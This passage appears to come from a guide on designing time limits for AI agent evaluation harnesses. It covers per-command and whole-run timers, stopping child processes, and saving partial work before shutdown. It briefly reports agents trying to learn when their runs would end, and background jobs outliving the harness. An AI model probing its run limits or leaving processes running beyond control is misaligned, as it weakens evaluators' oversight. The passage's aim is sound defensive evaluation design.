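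A separate timeout for each command stops one hung command from using up the whole run's time. One of the institute's examples allows 15 minutes for a task and 3 minutes for any command. Such timeouts don't by themselves limit the length of the run. Gumloop's *My Python Script Timed Out* lists a fixed limit of 300 seconds for each Python script that an agent runs, but the limit applies to each script separately, so an agent that ran 100 scripts of just under five minutes each would take more than eight hours. Gumloop also lets the agent change the 60-second limit on shell commands. Sonthalia and colleagues likewise let agents extend a 120-second default for commands, which is reasonable for long jobs if a separate timer limits the whole run.

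The timer must also stop child processes, the programs started by the agent's commands. These can continue in the background after the command has returned, or even after the harness has stopped. A working-time limit can miss them too. Inspect doesn't count background work while the run is waiting for something else, such as a person's approval, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. The institute therefore advises evaluators always to set a clock limit as well, such as 30 minutes for a run with 10 minutes of working time. Docker's max_time also measures working time, so it needs a similar clock limit.

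Shutting down the container is the surest way to end everything inside it, but it doesn't end jobs the agent has started on other machines. If agents can rent processors or submit jobs to a shared cluster, those jobs need their own time limits.

Stopping everything at once can destroy the result, so the timer must first save partial work. In *AgentTime*, 56 of the 1,991 runs left nothing to grade, because the agent had saved no answer or because the answer was lost when the run ended. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, a run that hadn't submitted an answer by the deadline received no score. This happened in 38% of runs on the task of predicting how RNA molecules fold, though some of those agents may have had usable predictions on disk.

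UK AISI's Inspect has a feature that saves the state of a run at regular intervals, but it waits for the current step to finish, so an hour can pass without a save if a command runs that long. Setting two deadlines is safer. At the first, the harness tells the agent to write down its best answer. At the second, software outside the container copies the working files and shuts the container down, whether or not the agent has responded. The interval between the deadlines has to be longer than a slow model call and the longest permitted command, or the agent may receive the instruction too late.

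Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation that reported agents trying to learn when their runs would end, so the timer must be somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent needs to know the time, a harness can show it a countdown, as in the negotiation study, while keeping the process that ends the run, its settings and the saved copies outside the container.
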